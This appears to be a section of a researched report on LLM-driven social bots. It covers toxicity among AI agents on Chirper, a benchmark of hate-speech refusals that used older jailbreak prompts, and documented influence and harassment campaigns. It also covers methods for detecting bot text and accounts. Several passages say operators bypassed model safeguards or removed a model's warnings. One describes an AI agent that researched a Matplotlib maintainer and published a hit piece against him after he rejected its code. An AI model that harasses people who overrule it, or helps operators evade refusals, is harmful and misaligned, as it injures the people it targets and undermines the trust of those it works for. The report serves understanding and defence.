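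Kilcher called the project a prank. In an interview reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he argued that people on /pol/ expect bots and "very bad language" and that the posts had hardly affected them. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, objected that he had experimented on people without their consent. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University led a public condemnation, according to AI Business's *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*, and the site that hosted the model took it down.

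The episode shows that one person could produce a tenth of a busy board's posts with a model anyone could download. It doesn't show whether the bots made anyone more hateful, because Kilcher had no comparable board without bots. His claim that they did little harm is just as uncertain.

### Toxic posts on Chirper

Toxic posts can appear without a hate campaign against anyone, as they do on Chirper, a social network where all accounts are AI agents. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024. It used Google's Perspective software, which gives text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and counted any post above 0.5 as toxic. By this measure, 31% of the agents had written at least one toxic post.

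The 31% is the share of agents that wrote at least one toxic post, and the share of posts that were toxic could be much lower. The agents wrote about 219 posts each on average. If they had all posted equally often and been equally prone to toxicity, one toxic post in about 600 would have produced that figure. Some agents were more toxic than others, but most of the toxic posts came from moderately toxic agents rather than a few extreme ones. "Humans" was among the most toxic topics, and one popular hashtag called for killing all humans.

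Agents that had posted something toxic received slightly more likes, views and comments than the others. This may be partly because agents that post often have more chances both to gain an audience and to write something toxic. When the researchers compared each of these agents' toxic and harmless posts, 80% of the agents got slightly more engagement on the harmless ones. The other 20% got far more on the toxic ones, so toxicity may attract attention for a minority of accounts.

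Toxic agents also tended to follow one another, but less than toxic people do, so toxic language was less confined to particular circles. On a scale where 0 means no such tendency and 1 means complete separation, the agents scored 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks from an earlier study. Connected agents also became more alike over time, which is consistent with influence, but the study didn't establish that toxicity passed from one agent to another.

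The researchers asked 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one again. Agents that first had to consider the harm the post might do were 43% less willing. This step might help a well-meaning operator whose bot starts posting toxic content, but an operator who wants abuse wouldn't add it. The study measured only what the agents said they would do. Its data are also old for this field, and no people took part in the conversations.

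### Do models still refuse to write hate speech?

Some language models now refuse to write hate speech much more reliably than before. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier test with nine models. They asked each model for negative, neutral and positive text about 34 groups, such as religions and nationalities. They also made the requests using two older prompts designed to get around the models' safeguards.

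| Model | Hateful outputs in the earlier test | Hateful outputs in the new test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 312 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | Not tested | 0 |
| GPT-OSS | Not tested | 0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Not tested | 1,253 |

Mistral-Instruct, a small open-weight model, produced hateful text in 68% of 1,836 attempts, even though only half of the requests asked for something negative. Another language model labelled the text. In a sample of 900 outputs, it agreed with people 88% of the time and was more likely to call harmless text hateful than the reverse, so the 68% may be somewhat too high.

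The zeros are encouraging, but people may still be able to get these models to write hate speech. The two bypass prompts came from the earlier study, so companies had had time to block them, and newer ones might work. The newest model in the test dates from August 2025. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which examined open-weight models, also warns that such results depend heavily on the choice of requests and on who judges the answers. GPT-OSS is an open-weight model, so a determined operator could train it to stop refusing.

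Language models' refusals to write hate speech do little against harassment that contains none. A model that would never insult a journalist might still write 2,000 polite questions about her story. Bot operators also don't need a language model to repost other people's abuse.

### Documented cases and predictions

In February 2026, OpenAI described a large harassment operation it had discovered through a single ChatGPT account linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the operations appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and they used AI models that the operators ran privately. The operators used dozens of tactics, including false reports to platforms.

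Some of the harassment went beyond social media. Operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident in the United States that their statements had broken the law, Taiwan News reported. They also forged US court documents to try to get social media content removed, but never fully carried out the plan. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but related work continued with other tools, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*.

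The case shows that an organisation using language models harassed people, but it is less clear how much of the abuse the models wrote. OpenAI could see what the user asked ChatGPT to do, but not what the private models produced. Staff may also have exaggerated the operations' success or size in the status reports to impress superiors. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, called the operations "resource intensive" (Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026)), and their use of hundreds of staff suggests that people still did much of the work.

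In the same month, a single AI agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. By his account, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he rejected a code change from the agent, called MJ Rathbun, because the project requires a person to take responsibility for any new code. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison 2026). It had searched his past work and used what it found to portray him as a hypocrite, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

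The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. In a follow-up that Longterm Wiki reposted, Shambaugh noted that the operator hadn't explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. If the operator is telling the truth, an LLM-driven account can harass someone without anyone having planned it. But outsiders can't easily check how far the operator's instructions encouraged the attack.

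Schroeder and colleagues predict "coordinated synthetic harassment", which would be worse than either case. Thousands of AI personas would pose as unconnected strangers, send tailored abuse to politicians, journalists or dissidents, and adapt to their responses. The Chinese operation used many accounts but also had a large staff, while MJ Rathbun tailored its attack but acted alone. The technology to tailor attacks across many automated accounts largely exists, but Schroeder and colleagues give no example of anyone having done so.

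### Effects on targets

Hate speech can harm people who never receive a message from a bot. Uyheng and Carley cite research in which repeated exposure to hate speech made readers less sensitive to it and more prejudiced. They also cite research in which online hate predicted offline hate, especially against Black and Muslim people. This research is about hate speech in general, so it applies to bots only to the extent that they expose people to more of it.

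The experts whom Facebook consulted agreed that coordinated attacks could have more far-reaching consequences for individual targets than spontaneous ones. Schroeder and colleagues worry that targets will withdraw from public life before a platform can tell an AI campaign from ordinary criticism. Even if the platform then removed every bot, the operator would have succeeded. Withdrawal is difficult to measure, because a journalist who stops covering a subject may not announce it and may have other reasons. Researchers would need to follow people harassed by bots and compare them with similar people who weren't. None of the bot studies described above did this.

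In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) examined retweets among people at the centre of the Black Lives Matter protests on Twitter in June 2020, and the same people's activity that September. They measured how many of each person's human contacts were also in contact with one another, and how closely connected whole communities were. Both measures fell more where people had been more exposed to bots during the protests, and the declines were concentrated among supporters of the movement.

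Li and colleagues suggest that bots weaken movements by dissolving ties between people, whatever the bots say. If so, bots might damage a movement without abusing anyone. But the researchers didn't assign exposure at random, and groups that attracted many bots may have been more likely to drift apart anyway. The bot detector labelled 55% of the central accounts as bots, or 42% at a stricter threshold. If many of these accounts actually belonged to busy protesters, the researchers left those people out of the human networks and counted contact with them as exposure to bots.

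## Who has used LLM-driven bots, and what did they achieve?

Governments, state propaganda offices, advertising firms and people working alone have used language models to run fake accounts or to write what the accounts post. Most campaigns that investigators have made public got little response from real people. Those investigators mostly work for AI companies, which see the operator's requests, or for social media companies, which see the accounts and their audience, so neither sees a whole campaign.

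### The Breakout Scale

To compare campaigns, investigators often use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now at OpenAI, proposed in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. It has six categories, based on where a campaign's content has travelled:

- Category One: the content stays in one community on one platform.
- Category Two: it appears on several platforms without spreading beyond its first community on any of them, or it spreads to several communities on one platform.
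- Category Three: it appears on several platforms and spreads to new communities there.
- Category Four: mainstream media outside the platforms pick it up.
- Category Five: celebrities or other very prominent people amplify it.
- Category Six: it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

If an operator's bots on X repost the story about the mayor only to one another, the campaign is in Category One. If he also opens accounts on Facebook and TikTok and nobody reads those either, it moves up to Category Two. If a local television station then reports the story, the campaign reaches Category Four.

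The scale doesn't measure how many people saw something or whether they believed it. A rumour on a small radio station can rank above a video that a million people watched on one platform. Companies also rate the campaigns they uncover, and they don't always apply the scale strictly. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operator with the automated fake-news program in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms. But it found no evidence that the videos had reached a wider audience, so Category Two seems to fit better.

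### A Russian bot farm in 2024

In July 2024 the US Justice Department said it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 social media accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm. The department said a deputy editor-in-chief at the Russian state broadcaster RT had led development of the software. It said an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, led the organisation behind the bots, with the Kremlin's approval and money. Some accounts posed as Americans and defended Russia's war in Ukraine.

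American, Canadian and Dutch agencies jointly reported that the software could create personas in bulk and write messages to suit each type. Officials called it AI-enhanced, but it is unclear how much of the text came from a large language model rather than from templates or copied posts.

The attribution is unusually strong because investigators could use search warrants to obtain records that outside researchers never see. There is much less evidence about the effect. The 968 accounts are the ones investigators searched, and the department didn't publish how many people read their posts. X suspended the accounts.

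### The campaigns compared

Most later cases come from three company reports published in 2026: Anthropic's September report on the misuse of Claude, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report*. X also reported a large bot farm in August, and *The New York Times* described several campaigns run by AI agents in September.

In the table, an attribution is "strong" if investigators tied the campaign to named people or organisations using more than one kind of evidence.

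| Campaign | Operator and attribution | Language model's task | Accounts | Autonomy | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian bot farm, 2024 | RT staff and an FSB officer; strong | Possibly messages | 968 searched | Central software under human control | Not published |
| False news sites | LKM Company, France; strong, but clients unknown | Rewriting news | About 70 for the sites, 250+ commenters | Automated writing | Little engagement; Category Two |
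| Malaysian platform | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Turkey; strong | Building software, rewriting news, inventing allegations | About 1,000 | Software managed accounts, people chose targets | Self-reported views in the millions; Category Two |
| Iranian institutions | Three state bodies; strong | Plans, manuals and posts | Not published | Run by staff and activists | Category Three |
| Telegram impersonation | People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group; central control unproven | Conversing as a real activist | One cloned account, plus Instagram networks | Shared agent with lasting memory | Category Two |
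| Kenyan political posts | Unidentified marketer; weak | Batches of 50 posts | Not published | Person requested each batch | Category One |
| Posts on US data centres | Probably a Chinese contractor; moderate | Comments, images and code | Not published | People directed the work | Category One |
| Iranian meme accounts | People in Iran; state backing reported | Some content, possibly the whole campaign | 35 | Disputed | About 79,400 followers |
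| Israeli for-hire network | Unnamed people in Israel; clients unknown | Comments | 1,259 | Automated commenting | About 248,000 Instagram followers |
| IntelEye | The company confirms its role but disputes the purpose | Comments | About 1,000 working | AI agents | Weak, by its own account |
| Bot farm announced by X | "Suspected Chinese"; weak | None established | About 200,000 | Unknown | Not published |

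### Seventy false news sites

Anthropic traced about 70 false news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The operator mainly used Claude to write articles. Software sent Claude real news stories with instructions to rewrite them in a fixed format and link to other articles on the same site, to improve the site's search ranking. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site, under the names of invented journalists.

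Sometimes Claude rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. It also added a political angle to stories that had none. A human staff could have done all this, but it would have needed people who could write in 20 languages.

Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts promoted the articles in comments. Many had AI-generated profile photos, and most were created in June and July 2025. Anthropic doesn't report that Claude wrote the comments, so these accounts may have been scripted bots that promoted articles written by a language model.

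The network's politics changed with its customers. Anthropic couldn't identify them but suspects that one or more had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The network's 318 articles about Congo are weak evidence for this, since they make up less than 4% of the total. The timing is more suggestive, because on 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of one another. In the network's first weeks, most of the fake personas following its X accounts also had ties to Congo.

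Most of the articles drew little visible reaction from real readers. Anthropic banned the operator before the network had built a genuine audience, so it isn't clear how the network would have done with another year.

### The Malaysian platform

Anthropic linked the Malaysian operation to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to its platform. The operator used Claude to build much of the software, including a program that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and ran the warm-up routine mentioned earlier. The operator also used Claude to build a system that combined census data with millions of voter records, so that customers could target each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty.

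The model also rewrote real Malaysian reporting for a false news site called Malaysia Pulse. Alongside these stories, the site carried articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, with the original source removed so that they looked like independent local journalism. The operators produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

A dashboard recorded the views and likes that the network generated for each target. The figures for one senior government official ran into the millions, but Anthropic couldn't verify them. Even if they are accurate, they may be poor evidence of how many people saw the posts, because the platform let a user set how many artificial views a target should receive. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. If X counted every view, a thousand bots could supply these by each viewing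 his posts 1,000 times, without any Malaysian voter seeing them.

The company had a good reason to record views because it was selling them. A customer might look at the dashboard and think he had reached a million people. The company pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

### Iranian institutions and a cloned activist

Anthropic also banned three accounts whose users worked within or for Iranian state propaganda institutions. One institution was a government body responsible for cultural relations abroad. Another ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. The users relied on Claude for planning as much as for writing. It produced operating manuals, personas, lists of targets and timetables for amplifying posts. It also turned official intelligence bulletins into posts in six languages, with plans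 for 20.

People still did much of the distribution. The Mashhad operation used dozens of activists to repackage official material and paid to promote it on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Some of those channels belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of Iran's military, or supported it. Anthropic rated the Iranian activity Category Three because it saw the content on several platforms, but many readers of those channels were presumably government supporters already.

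A group on the other side of Iranian politics used a language model more like a bot. Anthropic linked this campaign to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. The operators cloned a real activist's Telegram account and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style. The model then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Accounts in the operation also sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

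Experiments on imitating particular people suggest that close friends may notice something wrong. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the activist's contacts noticed, or whether any changed their views. The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and their wider database recorded people's arrest histories. Someone who confided in the fake activist could have put herself in danger even if she didn't believe the propaganda.

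The operators shared an AI agent that kept long-term memory files, including lists of approved sources and banned words. The agent could produce content without a person directing each session, but the organisation still had staff, including a committee that reviewed material before publication.

### What the models refused to do

The models refused some requests in several of these campaigns. Claude identified one Malaysian dossier as material for political defamation. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator ran propaganda through a radio station. Claude refused the operator's request to name real people as militants, which was meant to provoke action by the security forces. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

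According to OpenAI, ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". But the same users also made requests that looked much more like ordinary work. They got comments and images about data centres, and asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms.

Refusals seem to have prevented some of the worst content without stopping the campaigns. Anthropic found that in one Russian state-media operation, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user then told it to remove the warnings and present the claims as confirmed.

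### Campaigns run by AI agents

In September 2026, *The New York Times* reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used AI agents at nearly every stage of a campaign. According to a summary in *The Jerusalem Post*, the groups modified open-weight Chinese models to get around safeguards. Hundreds of agents then opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages. US officials called it one of the first times agents based on Chinese models had done all this.

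The campaigns were still "relatively crude", according to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026). They mattered mainly because so much of the work was automated. Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups, and two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

#### IntelEye

One of those companies was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. It used a DeepSeek model to run accounts that posted about Israel's coming elections, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Co-founder Maor Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given agents control of them, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, but he said they hadn't had much success.

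If the accounts all cost the same, IntelEye paid ten times the price of one account for each one that worked. The case also shows that an AI agent can run most of a campaign without creating accounts, because a vendor can supply them.

Sellek told the *Times* that "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns" and that the work was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Posting on both sides fits this explanation, since a researcher might not care who won, but it would also suit a company that wanted to demonstrate a product to customers of any party. A written research plan, an outside ethics review or a timely report to the platforms would make the explanation more convincing. Either way, Israelis who read the comments during an election campaign couldn't know that they were part of an experiment.

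#### The Iranian meme accounts

The Iranian campaign in the *Times* report closely matches one that Meta described three weeks earlier. In both, accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, posted memes critical of Republicans and tagged journalists and politicians. Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, whose operators claimed to be activists, students and graphic designers.

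But Meta reports only that AI generated some of the content. It also says it has not yet seen AI agents deployed "extensively at scale" by the people it investigates, which seems hard to reconcile with the *Times* account. They could both be right if US intelligence agencies saw software on the operators' side that Meta couldn't, since an agent and a person using the same account can look alike to the platform. And 35 accounts is a small network by Meta's standards, so Meta might not count even a fully automated one as "extensive". Without the evidence behind the officials' claims, outsiders can't determine how much of the campaign the agents ran.

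#### The Israeli comment network

Meta describes the automation in another network more clearly. It linked this network to people in Israel and believes the network worked for several clients. The operators ran main accounts that posed as local news sources, religious groups and activists in countries including France, the United Kingdom, Togo and Gabon. In an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child", clusters of automated accounts used an AI service to write relevant comments under the main accounts' posts.

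This resembles the mass reposting described earlier, but uses replies instead of reposts. Because the comments respond to the subject of each post, a visitor sees what looks like a discussion, and a recommendation algorithm may rank the post higher. Meta hasn't published a measurement of the extra reach the comments brought.

None of these public accounts shows that a campaign met all five conditions for an AI swarm. The *Times* campaigns come closest in coordination and autonomy, but little public evidence shows that their agents had lasting memories or adapted their messages to people's responses.

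### X's 200,000-account bot farm

In August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts". About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy. These accounts claimed that data centres were raising household electricity bills and straining the power grid, and some posted cartoons of rich data-centre operators. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X gave no further detail about the bot farm's operators, their ties to China, their reach or what the other accounts were doing.

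X's announcement therefore doesn't show that 200,000 bots campaigned against data centres. The rest may have posted spam, promoted other causes or done nothing. Meta, for example, removed about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Most were dormant, probably because their makers were letting them age before using or selling them.

The announcement also doesn't establish that the bots used language models. The best reason to suspect they did is a similar campaign that OpenAI had described in June. In that campaign, people in China used ChatGPT to write short comments and edit images about data centres and electricity prices, which were then posted on X by accounts that were likely fake. OpenAI said the operators probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients. The two campaigns had similar themes and both used cartoons, but neither company has publicly shown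 that the same people ran them.

OpenAI rated its case Category One. Most of the posts it found had little or no engagement, and it found no sign that the campaign had shifted public opinion. OpenAI has a stake in the matter because it needs data centres. That makes its finding of little effect more credible, since a larger effect would have made it easier to blame China for criticism of the company.

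X and OpenAI both described the underlying debate as legitimate, but Republicans called on the FBI to investigate opposition to data centres as a Chinese "psyop", according to another TechRadar headline. The fact that 200 bots complained about rising electricity bills doesn't make a real person's complaint fake or wrong. If an official dismisses that person's complaint because of the bots, the campaign has damaged the debate without persuading anyone. Researchers would need to know what share of the posts and views came from the 200 accounts to work out how much of the opposition was artificial, and X hasn't published either figure.

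### Views, followers and engagement

Companies and operators measure reach in different ways, and the largest numbers are often the least informative. The operator's own software reported the millions of views on the Malaysian dashboard. Meta's follower counts are better evidence because the platform can count followers itself, but a follower may be a bot, never see a post, or follow the account only for its jokes.

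The Iranian meme accounts together had about 79,400 followers. If one in 20 saw a particular post, it would have reached about 4,000 of them. Meta called the campaign's reach "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited", according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The operators also messaged politicians and news outlets to propose joint posts, without success. The campaign still did well for a state-backed one, since these usually reach very few people.

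The Israeli network's main accounts had many more followers, about 248,000 on Instagram. Even if all 1,044 of the network's Instagram accounts had followed a main account, they would have made up less than half a percent of those followers. But the operators may have bought other followers, and Meta doesn't say how many were real.

Sophisticated use of AI didn't guarantee an audience. A Russian network invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, that claimed to be based in Israel and to measure countries' independence. The operation had some of the most elaborate personas in Meta's report, with AI-generated photos, biographies and videos of the same nonexistent analysts. OpenAI had found it before Meta did. *OpenAI חשפה* ("OpenAI revealed") (Ginzburg, 2026) describes what appears to be the same institute, which published stolen articles on its site and claimed links to Noam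 Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama.

The network spent about $6,400 on advertisements, but its Facebook pages had about 200 followers and its Instagram accounts another 200. If the advertisements had brought in all of these followers, each would have cost about $16.

Another network spent about $21,400 and had almost 190,000 followers, or about 11 cents per follower. Freelancers in France and Spain ran it, probably for Russian clients, and aimed it at France and several African countries. Meta found that the freelancers attracted people with patriotic but non-political advertisements, then put political posts in their feeds. The two networks had different aims and audiences, so comparing them isn't a fair test of their methods. But the network with the larger following seems to have gained it mainly through advertising rather than through convincing AI personas.

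Anthropic found that operations had the widest genuine reach when state outlets distributed their material. It rated the Central African operation Category Four because a local radio station broadcast its content every day. Unlike a new botnet, the station already had listeners. But one Claude-written post that Anthropic matched to a Russian outlet's Telegram channel had only about 2,000 views.

None of these figures shows that anyone changed their mind. To measure such changes, researchers would need to survey people before and after exposure, as Eady and colleagues did for the 2016 Russian trolls. No company has published such a study of an LLM-driven campaign.

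### How strong is the attribution?

Investigators may know where an operator was without knowing who paid him. The French and Spanish freelancers show how misleading location can be, and influence-for-hire firms such as LKM Company hide their clients almost by design. In Kenya, Anthropic found someone who had Claude write political posts in batches of 50 that praised a minister and attacked the opposition. He also advertised shops the same way. The political posts suited the ruling coalition, but that doesn't prove the coalition hired him.

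AI companies sometimes have better evidence because operators reveal who they are in their requests. The Iranian users tried to hide by using foreign phone numbers and disguising their connections, but they told Claude where they were and which institutions they worked for. Their documents had official branding, and public sources confirmed some of their roles.

An operator's own claims may be unreliable. Anthropic linked, with high confidence, a network of about 300 fake accounts to government officials in the United Arab Emirates. Part of the evidence was a planning file that named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. But a contractor could write such a file to impress a customer before any official had agreed to receive the work. Anthropic also relied on other evidence, but outsiders can't examine all of it.

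An attribution is more credible when someone else independently confirms it. The research project All Eyes on Wagner sent Anthropic the tip that led to the Central African operator and separately confirmed who was involved. Meta found the Burke Institute's accounts after OpenAI shared information. X published almost no evidence that would let others check its attribution to China.

### The campaigns nobody caught

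These campaigns are known because someone caught them and chose to publish the result. This can make campaigns in general look weaker or stronger than they are.

Suppose 20 of 100 campaigns reach large audiences. If the successful operators are also more careful, investigators might catch only 20% of their campaigns but 60% of the others. They would then publish 4 successful and 48 unsuccessful cases, and successes would appear to make up 8% of campaigns rather than 20%. But a large audience might make a campaign easier to notice. If investigators caught 80% of the successful campaigns and 30% of the rest, successes would make up 40% of the published cases.

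Anthropic stopped several campaigns before they could build an audience, so their low reach partly reflects how quickly it acted. It also selected its most notable and novel cases for its reports rather than typical ones. An operator who used only a private copy of an open-weight model would not appear in Anthropic's or OpenAI's reports unless someone else noticed him.

Meta found some use of generative AI in every network in its report, from profile photos to automated comments. This suggests that AI is now common in influence operations, but it doesn't suggest that LLM-driven bots are common, because a network with a single AI-generated photo counts the same as one that automates its comments.

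Broader monitoring doesn't yet show a surge in accounts. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* reports that China and Russia each had between 5,000 and 11,000 active inauthentic accounts on X throughout 2024 to 2026, and that the volume of posts halved over the period. Operators mostly reused old accounts, and few seemed to use AI agents to create new ones. The company can count only the accounts it recognises, so its figures could fall if bots become more convincing. The single bot farm X counted was about 18 times as large as China's highest yearly count, which suggests that the two companies were counting very different things.

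## Can LLM-driven bots be detected?

Researchers used to find many scripted bots by searching for duplicate posts, stock replies and clumsy, repetitive wording. Language models weaken all of these signals because they can word every post differently and respond to what people say. But they don't change an account's age or give it real social connections. The operator may also leave detectable patterns by registering hundreds of accounts in the same week, running them from the same servers, having them post on one schedule or aiming them all at the same targets. The fox8 botnet evaded Botometer, but shared links and mutual following still connected its accounts.

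### Classifying the text

Many detectors of AI-written text use a language model to measure how predictable each token in a passage is, then average the results. AI-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. The average for a long article is fairly stable, but in a ten-word reply a single odd word can change it substantially.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out how much this matters. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share α of human passages that are n₀ tokens long. If human writing gets the same average score at every length, the share it wrongly flags at n tokens is:

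1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, and z is the point with a share α of the curve above it. For an error rate of 1% at 200 tokens, z is 2.33. At 50 tokens, z is multiplied by √(50/200), or 0.5, so the error rate rises to 1 − Φ(1.16), about 12%.

In tests, a detector called Binoculars wrongly flagged a larger share of human passages when they were short. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of 200-token human passages, it flagged 29% of 10-token ones. Another detector's scores for human text shifted in the opposite direction as passages got shorter, so it flagged only 1% of the short human passages.

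Janga and Zhan kept the error rate at about 5% by setting a separate threshold for each text length, but this didn't make short texts more informative. With these thresholds, the detector Binoculars caught 59% of AI-written passages at 200 tokens, 22% at 50 and 11% at 10. Janga and Zhan suggest that a detector should not classify texts at lengths where it would miss too many AI-written passages.

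Tweets can be harder still to detect. *When Detection Fails* (2025) tested Binoculars on some tweets written with GPT-4o-mini. When set to flag 1% of human tweets, Binoculars caught only about 1% of the GPT-4o-mini tweets, which is no better than chance. A detector the researchers trained for the task caught about 60%.

Training a detector on text similar to what it will check can help a great deal. The detectors in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reached an AUC of about 0.97 (1 is perfect) on passages of only 125 characters. But they were trained on academic passages of the same length, and academic writing probably varies much less than replies on social media.

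In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) made more realistic training data by having language models imitate 6,326 real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages and reply in the same discussions. Their best detector separated the imitations from the real messages with an AUC of 0.97. But their detectors reached an AUC of only about 0.72 on single tweets from Fox8-23, the public collection of fox8 accounts.

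The detectors did much better when they averaged scores across an account's posts. One detector's AUC rose from 0.72 for single tweets to about 0.97 with 20 tweets per account, and to 0.99 with all of them. Averaging helps because random errors on different posts partly cancel out. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, 20 tweets would have been enough to pass 0.99. The actual gain was probably smaller because posts by the same account tend to resemble one another.

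Researchers can also leave out short texts. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of AI-written text on Reddit, counted only posts and comments of at least 250 tokens. This makes its detections more reliable, but its results don't cover the one-line replies that a botnet might send by the thousand.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text couldn't reliably identify bots, because people also use language models to translate, correct their grammar or draft an argument, and then post the result themselves. It would also miss bots that only repost, since they don't write any text.

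### Classifying the account

An account's history is harder to fake than its text. Katyal's *Account-history features for social bot detection* (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence on 2,432 hand-labelled Twitter accounts. A classifier that used only the account's age, follower counts, profile settings and names had an AUC of 0.977. One that used only the biography and one sample tweet scored 0.830, and combining them gave 0.981. When Katyal altered the bots' tweets to look more like human ones, the text classifier's performance fell, while the history classifier's was essentially unchanged.

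That last result was certain in advance, since the history classifier never reads the tweets. The choice of accounts also partly explains the high score. About 46% of the humans had Twitter's verification badge, compared with 1% of the bots, and a typical human account had about 10,000 followers. Public figures are easier to tell from bots than ordinary new users are. Katyal also notes that the method would miss bots that operators have built up for years and accounts stolen from real people.

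#### How TRACE-Bot works

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, combined text and account data to detect LLM-driven bots in particular. Their detector takes three kinds of input:

- **Profile:** the name, biography, location, creation date, follower counts, verification and settings.
- **Behaviour:** the order in which the account posts original tweets, retweets and replies.
- **Tweets:** scores from two existing detectors of AI-written text.

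The software records each account's behaviour as a string with one letter per tweet, O for an original, R for a retweet and P for a reply. It then compresses the string. A regular pattern such as OROROROROR takes up less space than an irregular one such as OOPRPPORRO, so the compressed size gives a rough measure of how mechanical the account is. The software also calculates the average, highest and lowest scores of each account's tweets, how much the scores vary, and how many are unusually high.

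The model has two channels. In the first, GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, turns the written parts of the profile into a list of numbers. In the second, a small neural network processes the numerical profile data, the account's behaviour and the AI-text scores. A final network takes both results and gives the probability that the account is a bot. GPT-2 processes only the profile text, so the tweets' wording affects the result only through the two detectors' scores.

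Wang and colleagues tested TRACE-Bot on two datasets. Fox8-23 has 1,140 accounts from the fox8 botnet and 1,140 human accounts. BotSim-24 has 1,906 simulated bots and 1,000 human accounts. They used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing.

| | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the full model | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Share of bots caught | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| Share of flagged accounts that were bots | 98.3% | 95.7% |
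| Accuracy with profile data alone | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy with tweet scores alone | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy with behaviour alone | 88.2% | 55.0% |

TRACE-Bot's high scores come almost entirely from profile data. A version using only that data matched the full model on Fox8-23 and beat it on BotSim-24. The results are therefore weak evidence that TRACE-Bot detects traces of a language model, which the AI-text scores were added to do.

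The datasets may also have made the task too easy. The fox8 bots in the test came from the same botnet as those in the training data, so TRACE-Bot had already trained on hundreds of accounts that probably had the same operator. The human accounts came from datasets made for earlier studies and may differ from the bots in ways unrelated to automation. In BotSim-24, the profiles may reveal how the researchers built their simulation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they used only English-language data and didn't thoroughly test TRACE-Bot on scripted bots. A better test would use a botnet with a different operator, along with ordinary people who joined the platform at the same time as the bots.

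### Finding coordination across accounts

An account that looks normal on its own may look suspicious when compared with 50 others. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes the usual method of comparing accounts. Researchers list which accounts took which actions, such as sharing a particular link, and connect accounts that have many actions in common. The method assumes that genuine users differ at least somewhat from one another.

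The number of shared actions means little unless we know how many to expect by chance. Suppose two accounts each post in 36 of the 720 two-minute periods in a day. If they post at random times, they should both post in about 36 × 36 / 720 = 1.8 of the same periods. If they share 15, something probably links them. But if both belong to people who post only between six and nine in the evening, there are just 90 possible periods, and they would share about 14 by chance.

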